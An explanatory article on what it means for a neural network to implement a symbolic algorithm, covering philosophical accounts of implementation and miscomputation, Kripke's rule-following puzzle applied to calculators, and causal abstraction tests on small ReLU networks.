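# Exact and approximate implementation of symbolic algorithms by neural networks

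## What it means for a network to carry out an algorithm

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. A symbolic algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that operates on discrete symbols by explicit rules, such as adding numbers column by column and carrying digits. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks often describe what they find as a symbolic algorithm, but the description often fits only roughly, or only on the inputs the network usually receives. Such a network might carry out some other procedure, or merely behave as if it followed the algorithm. Whether it implements the algorithm, meaning carries it out, depends on how "implement" is defined, including how far a network may deviate from an algorithm and still count as implementing it.

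### Two ways of adding

Each unit in a network multiplies each number it receives from other units by a weight (a number attached to the connection), adds up the results, and applies a fixed formula to the sum to produce its output, called its activation. A common formula is ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Units are usually arranged in layers. The input sets the activations of the first layer, each later layer computes its activations from the layer before, and the last layer gives the output. In most networks, a training procedure sets the weights, and nobody chooses them by hand or supplies a rule such as "carry the one". The procedure starts from random weights, compares the network's outputs with the correct ones on a set of examples, and repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

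As a function, addition only pairs inputs with outputs, such as 82 and 78 with 160. Column addition is a procedure for computing that output. It adds 2 + 8 to get 10, writes 0 and carries 1, then adds 8 + 7 + 1 to get 16, which gives 160. Another procedure involves no carrying and looks up the sum in a table of all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The two procedures compute the same function on those pairs, so you can't tell from the answers alone which one is being used. But deleting one line of the table removes only one sum, while deleting the rule for carrying from the units column makes 4,500 sums wrong. Column addition also works for larger numbers, such as 100 + 7, which aren't in the table.

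A 2026 course exercise from the University of Illinois sets up a similar contrast with a tiny language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text. In one version, the model learns to write the answer, 160, straight after the question. In the other, it first writes out the column sums and carries, so a reader can see the intermediate steps. When the model answers immediately, any intermediate steps are in its activations and need not resemble column addition.

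The neuroscientist David Marr drew the same distinction for information-processing systems in general, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply it to neural networks, with a cash register as their example. The register adds numbers. How it adds them is a separate question. It may use decimal or binary numerals, and with decimal ones it may start from the least significant digit and carry. Whether it is made of gears or silicon is a third question. When training goes well, it determines what a network does, but researchers still have to find out how the network does it.

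### Matching states to states

The simplest account of implementation comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's work in the 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, this account holds that a system performs a computation if and only if its physical states map to the computation's states and its transitions match the computation's transitions. Whenever the computation moves from state *s*1 to state *s*2, a system in a physical state that maps to *s*1 must go into one that maps to *s*2.

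A network's physical states are its patterns of activation. Because activations are continuous and symbols are discrete, the mapping has to assign many patterns to the same symbol. For example, every activation above 0.5 might count as the digit 1 and every lower one as 0. An activation of 0.97 where the algorithm has a 1 therefore causes no error, as long as the next state still maps to the right symbol.

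A mapping from a system's states to an algorithm's states doesn't by itself show that the system carries out the algorithm, because such mappings are too easy to find. Suppose a rock in the morning sun warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0 and the other two temperatures to 1, the rock has "computed" the sequence 0101, like a device that flips its own output at every step. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) argues that if an algorithm goes from state A to state B, a system that implements it must be such that it would go into B however it came to be in A. This must hold for every transition in the algorithm, including the many that a given run never reaches. The rock's mapping covers only what happened on one morning. Similarly, a network that passes through the right states on 82 + 78 has matched only one run of column addition.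 Causal abstraction, a formal theory of such mappings, lets researchers test the requirement by deliberately changing a network's internal states.

Chalmers requires the transition to occur in "all (or perhaps most)" situations. In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla (2016) holds that a system implements a model if the model describes it accurately, which means that the system must "reliably transit" between states as the model's instructions direct. Both "most" and "reliably" allow exceptions without specifying how many. Exact implementation allows none, so every state and transition of the algorithm must have a match in the system on a stated range of inputs and interventions. In approximate implementation, the match holds only to some degree, which can be measured by the size of the errors or the share of cases that go wrong.

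### Four ways to fall short

A description of a network as an algorithm can miss in four quite different ways.

- The numbers are slightly off on nearly every input. As Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, note, ReLU networks can only approximate ordinary multiplication, so one might return 0.2102 for 0.3 × 0.7.
- The outputs are exactly right apart from rare wrong ones. The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a contest for tiny transformers (the type of network behind large language models) that add ten-digit numbers, and one trained entry gets 99.95 per cent of its sums right.
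- The description is exact on one range of inputs and fails outside it. An adder that wraps round at a maximum value, like a car's odometer, agrees with ordinary addition on every sum below the maximum and on none above it.
- The outputs are right but the internal steps are not the algorithm's. The transformer in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2024) computes the digits of a sum in parallel streams, with different procedures for the first, middle and last digits.

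Numerical error and wrong outputs call for different measurements. Numerical error has a size, and rounding can remove it. If each digit comes out within 0.5 of its true value and is then rounded, the next step starts from exact digits. Without rounding, small errors may accumulate until a digit changes and the network gives a wrong output.

The measured rate of rare wrong outputs depends on which inputs are tested. In the sum 9,999,999,999 + 1, a carry runs through all ten columns. A column passes a carry along when its two digits add up to exactly 9, which happens one time in ten with random digits. A random pair of ten-digit numbers therefore produces a full-length carry chain less than once in a billion. A network that failed only on these chains would look flawless under random testing. It would be accurate to call this a domain-limited match, because column addition would describe the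 network exactly on shorter chains but not on the longest ones. The contest's checking program tests 10,000 random pairs and ten edge cases, including maximal carry chains.

Failures beyond a boundary tend to appear under distribution shift, when a network receives a different kind of input from the kind it was trained or analysed on, such as twelve-digit sums instead of ten-digit ones. Unfaithful internal steps may never show in the outputs. A network with such steps can add perfectly, and can even implement some algorithm exactly, though not the one described.

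### Exact networks, built and trained

Nothing about networks as such makes these shortfalls inevitable. In 1943 McCulloch and Pitts, in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, described nets of idealised neurons that either fire or stay silent. A neuron fires when enough of its excitatory inputs fired a moment before and none of its inhibitory inputs did. Firing can therefore stand for the truth of a statement. McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Pitts, a logician, proved that the correspondence runs both ways. For every neuron in a net without loops, a logical formula describes when it fires. And for every formula that combines statements by "and", "or", "not" and delays in time, some net realises it, on the one condition that the formula comes out false when all its elementary statements are false. (A net of this kind cannot start firing out of silence.)

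For example, a small network can add one column of binary digits. Two input neurons represent the digits *p* and *q*, firing for 1 and staying silent for 0. A carry neuron needs two active inputs, so it fires only if both digits are 1. An "either" neuron needs just one, so it fires if at least one digit is 1. The "either" neuron excites a sum neuron and the carry neuron inhibits it, so the sum neuron fires a moment later if and only if one digit is 1 and the other is 0. The network's states and transitions match the algorithm's by design, without exception. McCulloch and Pitts added that a net that can read and write a tape can compute exactly the same numbers as a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a digital computer.

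A net whose connections change as it learns has an equivalent with fixed connections and some extra loops, and one can reason about the fixed net instead. But McCulloch and Pitts denied that this formal equivalence was a factual explanation of learning in real nerves, which they attributed to lasting physical change. The fixed net is an early example of a system that produces the right outputs through different internal steps.

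Kratsios and colleagues also obtain exactness with ReLU units, whose outputs are graded rather than all-or-nothing. They start from a circuit, a diagram in which elementary operations, or gates, feed into one another, and replace each gate with a small ReLU network that computes the same operation. For the carry above, they could use ReLU(*p* + *q* − 1), which equals 1 when both digits are 1 and 0 otherwise; the sum digit is then *p* + *q* minus twice the carry. On a digital computer, the network emulates the circuit exactly, provided that its weights have slightly more numerical precision than the data. It needs roughly as many units as the circuit has gates, and its wiring has roughly the circuit's shape. Kratsios and colleagues contrast this step-by-step reproduction with older approximation theorems, which guarantee that some network comes close to a given function but treat the function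 as a black box.

With ReLU units, the result is guaranteed to be exact only when the inputs are proper symbols, here 0 or 1. If both inputs to the carry unit are 0.9, it returns 0.8, which is neither digit. A neuron of the 1943 type could not return 0.8, because it has only two possible outputs.

Some weights carry out an algorithm exactly, but training may not find them. In Papailiopoulos's contest, the smallest entry with hand-set weights has 10 parameters (adjustable numbers) and the smallest fully accurate trained entry has 62. Both score 100 per cent. The designer of a hand-set network can argue from its weights that every sum must come out right, but for a trained network the score is often the only evidence. The contest's range contains 10²⁰ possible pairs of numbers. A network that erred on one pair in a million would pass a test of 10,000 random pairs about 99 times in 100 and still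 get a hundred trillion sums wrong.

Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) observe that networks trained on discrete operations fail to generalise perfectly to new inputs, but prove in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* that under special conditions they can. Each training example in their proof is a single local rule of binary addition, such as what becomes of a column that holds two 1s, rather than a whole sum. The examples are encoded so that the rules don't interfere with one another, and forty are enough for ten-bit numbers. The trained system applies the rules repeatedly, moving carries from column to column and rounding after every pass to remove noise. It completes the sum in at most twice as many passes as there are digits. The proof covers two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, and a large enough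 ensemble of them executes the whole addition correctly with high probability.

Training can thus produce an exact implementation in principle, at least when someone has already split the algorithm into its rules and supplied them to the network one by one. The finite networks that people use and study learn from ordinary examples and have no such guarantee. How to describe their relation to the algorithm is an open question. Some philosophers would call the algorithm an idealization, meaning a deliberate falsehood that helps explain what the network does. Others would call it a real pattern, meaning a regularity worth stating despite its exceptions.

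### Why the answer matters

In the 1980s neural networks became a rival theory of the mind, called connectionism. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, defended the older theory, which they called Classical, that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols. A Classical machine with "A&B" on its tape writes "A" because of the form of the expression, so it will also get from "C&D" to "C". In the connectionist counterpart, a node labeled "A&B" excites a node labeled "A". The node has no parts, although its label does, and its link to the "A" node does not help the network get from "C&D" to "C".

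The philosopher Fodor and the cognitive scientist Pylyshyn accepted that symbols could reside in networks, and wrote that a network "can perfectly well implement a Classical architecture". But they argued that this would leave the symbolic theory of mind unchanged, and that the theory of networks would then be no more relevant to the psychology of thought than biophysics or quantum mechanics. They compared this to modelling molecules, which nobody claims provides a new theory of geology. The dissertation *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate* (1998) takes up the resulting dilemma for connectionists, that their models either implement Classical ones or cannot model cognition. It argues that some networks cannot be implementations of Classical models on any plausible reading of "implementation".

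Approximate matches make the dilemma harder to apply. Fodor and Pylyshyn required the physical counterparts of the symbols, and their structure, to cause the system's behaviour. If a network agrees with a symbolic algorithm on 99 inputs in 100, something other than the algorithm's rules produces the output that differs, and it may well produce the other 99 too.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a system's observable behaviour always results from symbol processing together with the medium that realises it, so unreliable performance is no evidence against symbols. This is persuasive when the lapses are noise or come from a shortage of memory, but much less so when they follow a pattern that one can predict from the weights and never from the algorithm. In those cases the theory of the network correctly predicts behaviour that the symbolic theory gets wrong, and it is hard to see why the network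 theory should count only as a theory of implementation.

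## A pocket calculator that sometimes fails

A pocket calculator is a standard example of a machine that adds, but it too matches column addition imperfectly. Its voltages are never exactly right, some sums are too long for its display, and a hot or worn chip can produce wrong digits. People still say that it adds, and their justification may also apply to neural networks, or it may depend on something that only the calculator has, such as a designer.

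### How voltages become digits

A calculator's chip consists of logic gates, small circuits that take in one or more binary digits and put one out. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. The wires carry voltages, which can take any value, so engineers assign a range of voltages to each digit. In one long-used family of 5-volt chips, a gate treats any input below 0.8 volts as 0 and any input above 2.0 volts as 1. Its output must be below 0.4 volts for a 0 and above 2.4 volts for a 1. Engineers call the 0.4-volt difference between the input and output limits the noise margin.

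Suppose a 0 leaves one gate at 0.4 volts and picks up 0.3 volts of interference. It arrives at 0.7 volts, and the next gate still treats it as 0. That gate uses the power supply to produce a new output within the strict limits, which removes the interference just as rounding removes small numerical errors in a network.

The margin makes wrong digits rare but not impossible. If the interference on a wire follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 volts, it exceeds 0.4 volts in the harmful direction about six times in 10¹⁶. Doubling the standard deviation to 0.1 volts makes this about fifty billion times as frequent, or about three times in 100,000. A chip can therefore work for years and then fail frequently after a modest change in its condition.

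Tucker (2018) argues in *How to Explain Miscomputation* that the engineers' choice of voltage ranges has to match the system's behaviour. One could treat every voltage up to 5 volts as a single digit, or split the range at 2.5 volts to get two digits. If the system's outputs never depend on which side of 2.5 volts an input falls, there is only one digit. But behaviour does not determine which digit is 0 and which is 1, and Tucker accepts that this is a matter of convention. A gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high is an AND gate if "high" means 1, and an OR gate if "high" means 0.

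Overflow can make a calculator fail even without noise. An eight-digit calculator holds numbers up to 99,999,999, and adding 1 to that number gives a nine-digit total. Many models display an error sign, but a simpler design would drop the ninth digit and show 0. Just under half of the 10¹⁶ possible input pairs have a nine-digit total, so the simpler design agrees with addition on only slightly more than half of its inputs. It agrees on all of them with addition modulo 100,000,000, which keeps only the last eight digits of the total.

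### Kripke's question about machines

The philosopher Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that a machine computes one function and not another. He raised this in a long footnote to his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, and at greater length in a 1984 lecture. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) explains the lecture from a transcript. The footnote starts from Wittgenstein's remarks on ideal and real machines. In a passage that the philosopher Gandon quotes, Wittgenstein wrote that people talk as if a machine's parts could move in only one way, without considering that the parts might bend, break off or melt.

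The book's main argument is about people. Verheggen restates it in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, using Kripke's example. Suppose you have only added numbers smaller than 57. A sceptic asks how you know that by "+" you meant *plus* and not *quus*, a function that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The two functions agree on everything you have computed so far, but for 68 + 57, *plus* gives 125 and *quus* gives 5.

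*Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions* (Guardo, 2012) lists Kripke's objections to the answer that you were disposed to say 125 all along. A person's dispositions cover only a finite part of the function, and they include dispositions to make mistakes. They also determine only what you *will* answer, not what you *should* answer if you mean addition.

The same difficulties arise for machines. Burgess illustrates the first with "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers below some enormous *N* and zero otherwise. If *N* is larger than any number anyone will ever give a machine to multiply, no machine will ever receive an input on which the two functions differ. Mistakes cause the second difficulty. A calculator with a worn chip may be disposed to show a 6 instead of an 8 whenever it gets hot, and its full set of dispositions then fits some untidy, unnamed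 function better than it fits addition.

One reply is that the calculator would give the true sum under ideal conditions, with no faults and unlimited storage. Linguists reason similarly when they distinguish competence, a speaker's underlying ability, from performance, what the speaker actually does. Kripke thought the reply circular because a machine malfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, so malfunctioning is not a physical property like mass or temperature. Burgess grants that malfunctioning *as an implementation of a given program* may be a physical property. But a calculator that shows 0 for 99,999,999 + 1 is malfunctioning if it is an adder and working perfectly if it is a modulo adder. We must already know which of the two it is to know which conditions are ideal for it.

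*Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (Buechner, 2018) extends the argument to physical computers generally. At each step of a run, the machine could be working normally and computing one function, or breaking down while computing another. Buechner concludes that we may never know just what computers are unless someone solves this problem.

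Another reply appeals to the designer, who intended the calculator to add. According to Burgess, people overlook the problem in everyday life because the machines they meet have designers. But Kripke was arguing against functionalism, the view that mental states are functional states like those of a running program, and no human designed the brain. Even for a calculator, the reply moves the problem from the machine to the designer's mind, because the sceptic can then ask what makes it true that the designer meant addition and not some function that differs from it on numbers nobody has considered.

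Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, answered that the standard account of physical computation needs only a minor and natural elaboration to escape the charge of circularity. Such an elaboration could, for instance, state the operating conditions in purely physical terms, such as a temperature between 0 and 40 degrees, a minimum battery voltage and a maximum resistance for every connection. None of these conditions refers to addition, so saying that the calculator gives true sums whenever they hold is not circular. This handles heat and wear but not overflow, because no temperature or voltage gives an eight-digit calculator a ninth digit. Someone would have to say how to extend the machine, and only some of the possible extensions continue addition.

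The machine's construction is also evidence of which function it computes. A device that computed *quus* would need a part that responds to whether a number has reached 57, and an ordinary adder has no such part. It uses much the same circuit for every column, which combines two digits with a carry and passes on the next carry. To call it a *quus* machine with a missing 57-detector, one would have to say that every unit ever sold is broken in the same way. This seems a good reason to say that the calculator adds within eight digits, but beyond that there is no circuit to inspect.

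The obstacle here is storage, and addition needs unusually little of it. Kripke spent much of the lecture explaining that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can add but cannot multiply. To add two numbers column by column from the right, the machine only has to store whether it is carrying a 1, so even a small one could in principle add numbers of any length. Multiplication requires more storage as the numbers get longer, so no machine with bounded storage can multiply all numbers correctly.

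### Errors and the standards behind them

Philosophers speak of miscomputation when a system computes, but computes wrongly. A calculator with a flat battery doesn't miscompute, because it isn't computing at all. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini holds that a system miscomputes when it "fails to follow every step of the procedure it's supposed to follow" through to the correct output. The word "supposed" calls for a standard, and Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, lists five that Piccinini distinguishes. A calculator could violate any of them:

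- The designer's intentions: the designer wanted rounded results but drew a circuit that cuts off the extra digits.
- The blueprint: the factory connected a gate to the wrong wire.
- What the factory actually built: a gate that worked yesterday fails in the heat.
- Correct programming: the stored instructions for the percentage key contain a mistake.
- Correct usage: the user presses × instead of +.

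An output can be an error by one of these standards and correct by another. If a calculator is miswired and shows 5 for 2 + 2, that output is wrong according to its blueprint but correct for the circuit as built.

Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, point out that what philosophers of technology call "malfunction" is only one type of miscomputation. They distinguish errors of functioning, such as the gate that fails in the heat, from errors of design. Dewhurst places Piccinini's other four kinds among the errors of design, though it is a stretch to call the user a designer. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, make a related argument about software as a type, meaning the program itself and not a copy running on some machine. They argue that it may have unwanted side effects but cannot fail to do what it is supposed to do in the way a physical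 device can, and that if the code is wrong, the designer made the mistake.

Tucker argues that what a system computes depends only on its internal organisation, while what it ought to compute depends at least partly on something outside it, such as a designer's intentions, an evolutionary history or a role in a larger system. He imagines three devices that are all supposed to output a 0, meaning any positive voltage up to 5 volts, when both inputs are 0. The first does. The second is damaged and outputs 9 volts, so it computes a different function and miscomputes. The third is so badly damaged that it outputs nothing, and it doesn't compute at all. Kripke's question about the calculator that drops the ninth digit then becomes two questions, what it computes and what it ought to compute. It computes addition modulo 100,000,000, and if its designer wanted unlimited addition, it miscomputes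 when the sum has more than eight digits.

Dewhurst denies that anything miscomputes. Suppose a change in an AND gate's sensitivity makes it behave as an OR gate. On Dewhurst's view, the gate now correctly follows the rule embodied in its new physical structure. The component has gone wrong without miscomputing. The disagreement with Tucker is smaller than it looks, because Dewhurst allows that mismatches between actual and proper function explain what people usually call miscomputation. Neither Dewhurst nor Tucker says much about temporary noise. A gate that lets one wrong digit through in a year has the same structure before and after, so it has not acquired a new rule. Tucker sets such errors aside by assuming that a system always manifests its dispositions.

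### Matching within a tolerance

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, allow for small deviations from the start. They begin with scientific experiments. A physicist represents a physical system by an abstract state and uses a theory to calculate what that state will become. Meanwhile, the system itself changes, and the physicist represents the result abstractly as well. If *m* is the predicted state and *m*′ the state that represents the actual outcome, the theory passes when

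|*m* − *m*′| < ε,

where ε is the tolerance. Its size depends on the context. An undergraduate who measures a well-studied device for an assignment can accept a larger difference than a team that is looking for the Higgs boson.

A computer reverses the roles, because the user relies on the physical process to find out what the abstract procedure would give, without carrying out the procedure. To add the binary numbers 01 and 10, the user encodes them as voltages in two registers, the hardware changes the voltages, and the user decodes the result as 11. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) explicitly applies the tolerance to this cycle by requiring the physical and abstract routes to agree to within ε in a correctly working computer.

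Tolerance can apply either when physical states are read as symbols or when the system's answer is compared with the algorithm's. In a digital calculator, a range of voltages counts as the same digit, and the digits can then match the algorithm exactly. A slide rule has no such ranges. It gives the product of 2.34 and 5.67 as about 13.3, so the tolerance has to apply to the answer itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, allow only the first kind of tolerance. Their mapping can assign many low-level states to one symbol, but interventions on the system and on the algorithm must then have exactly the same effects. Horsman and colleagues consider absolute agreement stricter than what scientists require in practice.

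Their inequality limits how large a deviation can be, but not how often deviations occur. It therefore suits the slide rule better than the calculator. Because the calculator gets a digit wrong on rare occasions, it needs a second tolerance for how often errors occur, which someone also has to choose.

Horsman and colleagues also require a well-tested theory of the device that justifies confidence in untested cases. Semiconductor physics and the circuit diagram provide one for the calculator. Users of a trained network often have only its test score, which doesn't explain why the next sum will come out right. The network may still be adding, but its users can't justifiably treat it as a computer for addition, except perhaps on the kinds of sums they have tested.

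*When does a control system compute?* notes that scientists debug their abstract model when its prediction disagrees with the outcome. People instead repair or replace a calculator that adds incorrectly. Both reactions are reasonable for a trained network. The same wrong sum may lead a company that sells the network as an adder to retrain it, and a researcher who has described its inner workings as column addition to revise the description.

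### What could make a network's answer wrong

Suppose a network has learned to add from correct examples whose totals have at most eight digits. It makes no mistakes on such sums, but on longer ones it gives only the last eight digits of the total, like a calculator that drops the ninth. No component has failed, because the network's weights determine an output for every input, as a program does, and the computer running the network has calculated exactly that output. The answers therefore match what was built, and nobody wrote a program or drew a circuit diagram for addition to compare them with. The answers on longer sums can be wrong only by some other standard.

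The training objective, the formula that scores the network's outputs during training, is an obvious candidate for the standard of correctness. It defines an error exactly for every training example, even when the example is wrong. If the data include 7 + 5 = 13, a network that outputs 12 scores worse than one that outputs 13. The objective provides no standard for totals longer than eight digits, because addition and modulo addition both score perfectly on all the training examples.

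Errors can instead be judged by what the trainers wanted, which is again the designer's intention and does extend to long sums. If the trainers wanted an adder, the network's wrong totals for those sums are errors. This standard works less well for a language model than for a network trained to add, because a language model's initial training only requires it to predict text. If people often write the wrong total for a certain sum, that total may be the best prediction.

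Training might supply a standard that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. It keeps the changes in a network that reduce its errors, somewhat as natural selection preserved hearts that pumped blood well. Tucker counts evolutionary history as a possible source of norms. Burgess disagrees, and holds that Darwinians can say what the heart does but not what it is for.

Even if a history of selection can create a standard, it may not create a definite one. Buckner (2021), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, shows why using the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of representation. On this theory, learning puts an internal state in control of behaviour because of something the state indicates, and that is what the state represents. If the state must have correlated perfectly with that thing during learning, it can misrepresent only in a new environment, but real learners also make mistakes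 while they learn. If a weaker correlation is enough, too many things qualify as what the state represents. For example, the state that makes a bird snap at a fly correlates to some degree with houseflies, flies, prey, and small dark moving specks. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* compares this philosophical project to the hope in AI alignment that a system's goals can be read from its physical make-up.

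Training preserved the adding network's mechanism for getting the digits right in sums of up to eight digits, so an occasional wrong digit in those sums is an error. Selection doesn't determine what counts as an error in longer sums, because addition and modulo addition never differed during training, so training cannot have selected the network for one over the other.

Buckner proposes that a representation is about whatever the system would come to track better as it revises itself in response to its own failed predictions. If a bird snaps at specks, finds that they don't taste as expected and gradually learns to ignore everything but flies, then its representation was of flies, and snapping at other specks was a mistake. Buckner's main example is a network that models the hippocampus, a brain region involved in learning and memory. The network predicts its next inputs, compares the prediction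 with what arrives, and adjusts its connections to reduce the difference.

Buckner requires the system to detect its errors itself. He excludes supervised learning, in which an outside signal marks each answer right or wrong, because the programmer who supplies the signal then does the work that the theory is meant to explain. The adding network learned from such signals, so by this standard its answers on long sums are not errors. A network whose weights no longer change also cannot revise itself in the way Buckner describes.

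Buckner's theory applies better to networks that learn by predicting their own input, such as a language model in training. If the model went on learning from texts that contain long sums with correct totals, it would probably move towards ordinary addition, and its earlier answers would count as mistakes. The same answers would count as correct if the texts came from machines that drop the ninth digit, because the model would then move towards modulo addition. Buckner developed the theory for whole animals, whose surroundings are fairly stable. A network's future inputs depend on what people decide to feed it, so its likeliest future is a much less secure basis for judging which answers are correct.

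On the simplicity proposal, the right description of a network is the simplest one that fits its behaviour, and an output that departs from that description is an error. The proposal does not take the past or the future into account. Addition is simpler than *quus*, which needs an extra clause about 57. If a network gives scattered wrong digits, "addition, with rare exceptions" is much simpler than a function that includes every wrong digit, so the wrong digits are errors.

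The proposal also covers inputs unlike the training data, but people may not expect its verdict. The network in the example always fits the description "addition, keeping the last eight digits". That description is barely longer than "addition", which would be false of every sum longer than eight digits. By the standard of simplicity, the network therefore does modular addition and makes no errors. If its answers on longer sums had been erratic, the simplest description would probably have been "addition up to eight digits", which doesn't cover those answers. In both cases, the answers on longer sums would not count as failed attempts at addition.

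Simplicity also depends on the language of the description, even when researchers measure it by the description's length. In a language that has a basic word for *quus* and none for *plus*, addition needs the extra clause. In the 1982 book, Kripke rejected the appeal to simplicity for another reason. He argued that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses, but it cannot determine what the hypotheses are or what fact would make one of them true. This objection need not matter to a researcher who only wants to predict the network's outputs, and who can still use a short description that fits them. It is more serious for anyone who says that the network was supposed to add and got the long sums wrong.

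## A small network that compares pairs

Calling a network's answer an error requires an algorithm to compare it with, and it is hard to tell which algorithm a large network's internal steps resemble. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network with thirteen variables, small enough to check by hand. It decides whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Two squares are like two circles because both pairs match, and a square and a circle are like a star and a moon because neither pair does. Two squares are not like a star and a moon, because only the squares match.

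Psychologists use versions of this task to test abstract thought because it requires comparing two relations, not just two objects. Humans can do it, though two-year-old children and chimpanzees need help from explicit symbols. Some researchers have argued that the task requires a symbolic mind and that neural networks would not generalise correctly on it.

The obvious symbolic algorithm compares the two objects in each pair, then compares the results. As a circuit, it has four inputs, A1 to A4, each of which is 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2 and 0 otherwise, and B2 is the same function of A3 and A4. The output C is 1, meaning "alike", if B1 equals B2.

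### Interventions with the same effects

Causal abstraction treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. Intervening on a variable means overriding its rule and holding it at a chosen value while the rest of the model runs as usual. For example, holding B2 at 1 means that A3 and A4 no longer affect C.

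Let *L* be the detailed model, here the network, and *H* the simple one, here the algorithm. Anyone who proposes that *H* is an abstraction of *L* has to supply two mappings. One, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and the other, ω, translates interventions. The abstraction is exact if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*)).

On the left, someone intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, they translate the intervention, perform it on the algorithm and run the algorithm. Both routes must end in the same state. This condition is a testable form of Chalmers's requirement that a system in state A would go to state B however it came to be in A.

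In a constructive abstraction, each of the algorithm's variables must also correspond to its own group of network variables, and the groups must not overlap. The mapping ignores any network variables left over.

### Thirteen variables

The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output. The units of the first hidden layer compute

*h*1 = ReLU(*x*1 − *x*2), *h*2 = ReLU(*x*2 − *x*1), *h*3 = ReLU(*x*3 − *x*4), *h*4 = ReLU(*x*4 − *x*3).

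At most one of *h*1 and *h*2 is above zero, so their sum is the size of the difference within the first pair. Call it *a*, and call the difference within the second pair *b*. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(*a* − *b*), ReLU(*b* − *a*), *a* and *b*, and the first two of these add up to |*a* − *b*|. The output unit gives these four units the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so the output is

*y* = ReLU(|*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*)).

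An output of 0 means "alike", and anything above 0 means "not alike". If every input is 0 or 1, there are only four cases.

| *a* | *b* | Value before the last ReLU | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | alike | alike |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | not alike | not alike |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | not alike | not alike |
| 1 | 1 | −1.98 | alike | alike |

The last two weights have to be negative. If they were 0.99 instead of −0.99, two pairs that both differ would give 1.98, and the network would wrongly classify them as "not alike". *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a fuller statement of the theory, describes a larger network of the same design and writes these weights as −(1 − ε), where ε is a small positive number (0.01 here). If ε were zero, the network would classify everything as alike, because |*a* − *b*| − (*a* + *b*) is never positive.

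For the algorithm to be an abstraction of the network, their internal states must match as well as their answers. We map *h*1 and *h*2 together to B1, with B1 = 1 when they are equal, and map *h*3 and *h*4 to B2 in the same way. The mapping ignores the second hidden layer. We can test this mapping with interchange interventions, which replace an internal state with the state it would have had on a different input. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1 the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the network answers "not alike". On the input 1, 0, 0, 0 the first pair differs, which makes *h*1 = 1 and *h*2 = 0. If we copy those two values into the first run, *a* becomes 1 while *b* stays at 1, and the answer changes to "alike". In the algorithm, the same intervention changes B1 from 1 to 0. B2 is already 0, so C becomes 1, which also means "alike".

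The other exchanges work too. With inputs of 0 and 1, each group of hidden units has three possible states: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two groups therefore have nine combinations of states. The output depends only on *a* and *b*, so the four rows of the table cover all nine. On these inputs the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network.

The mapping has to leave out some states that no input produces. For example, no input makes *h*1 and *h*2 both 5. If someone set them to those values, their equality would seem to mean "same", but the rest of the network would respond as if the first pair differed by 10. The definition allows a mapping to omit states that no input produces, so even an exact abstraction of this kind makes no prediction about the omitted states.

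### Redescribing the variables

The designers of this network gave each comparison its own hidden units. Training rarely does that. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with an even smaller network that computes "*p* and *q*". It has two hidden units,

*h*1 = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q* and *h*2 = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*,

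and it answers "true" if their sum is above 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when *p* and *q* are both 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

To test whether *h*1 stores *p* and *h*2 stores *q*, we take the input *p* = 0, *q* = 1 and replace *h*1 with its value when both inputs are 1, which is 0.60. The matching change in the algorithm sets *p* to 1, so the algorithm outputs "true". The network computes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and outputs "false". The test fails because the hidden units are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit contains some of *p* and some of *q*. Rotating them back gives two new variables that equal *p* and *q* exactly. If we rotate the hidden state, replace one of the new variables with its value from another input, and rotate the result back, every replacement has the same effect as in the algorithm.

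When a network's weights are learned rather than set by hand, Geiger, Wu and colleagues search for a suitable rotation by adjusting it gradually, much as training adjusts weights. They trained a network on the pair-comparison task until it made no mistakes, and found a rotation under which all the tested interchange interventions agreed with the three-step algorithm. Geiger and others had found no grouping of single units that gave full agreement.

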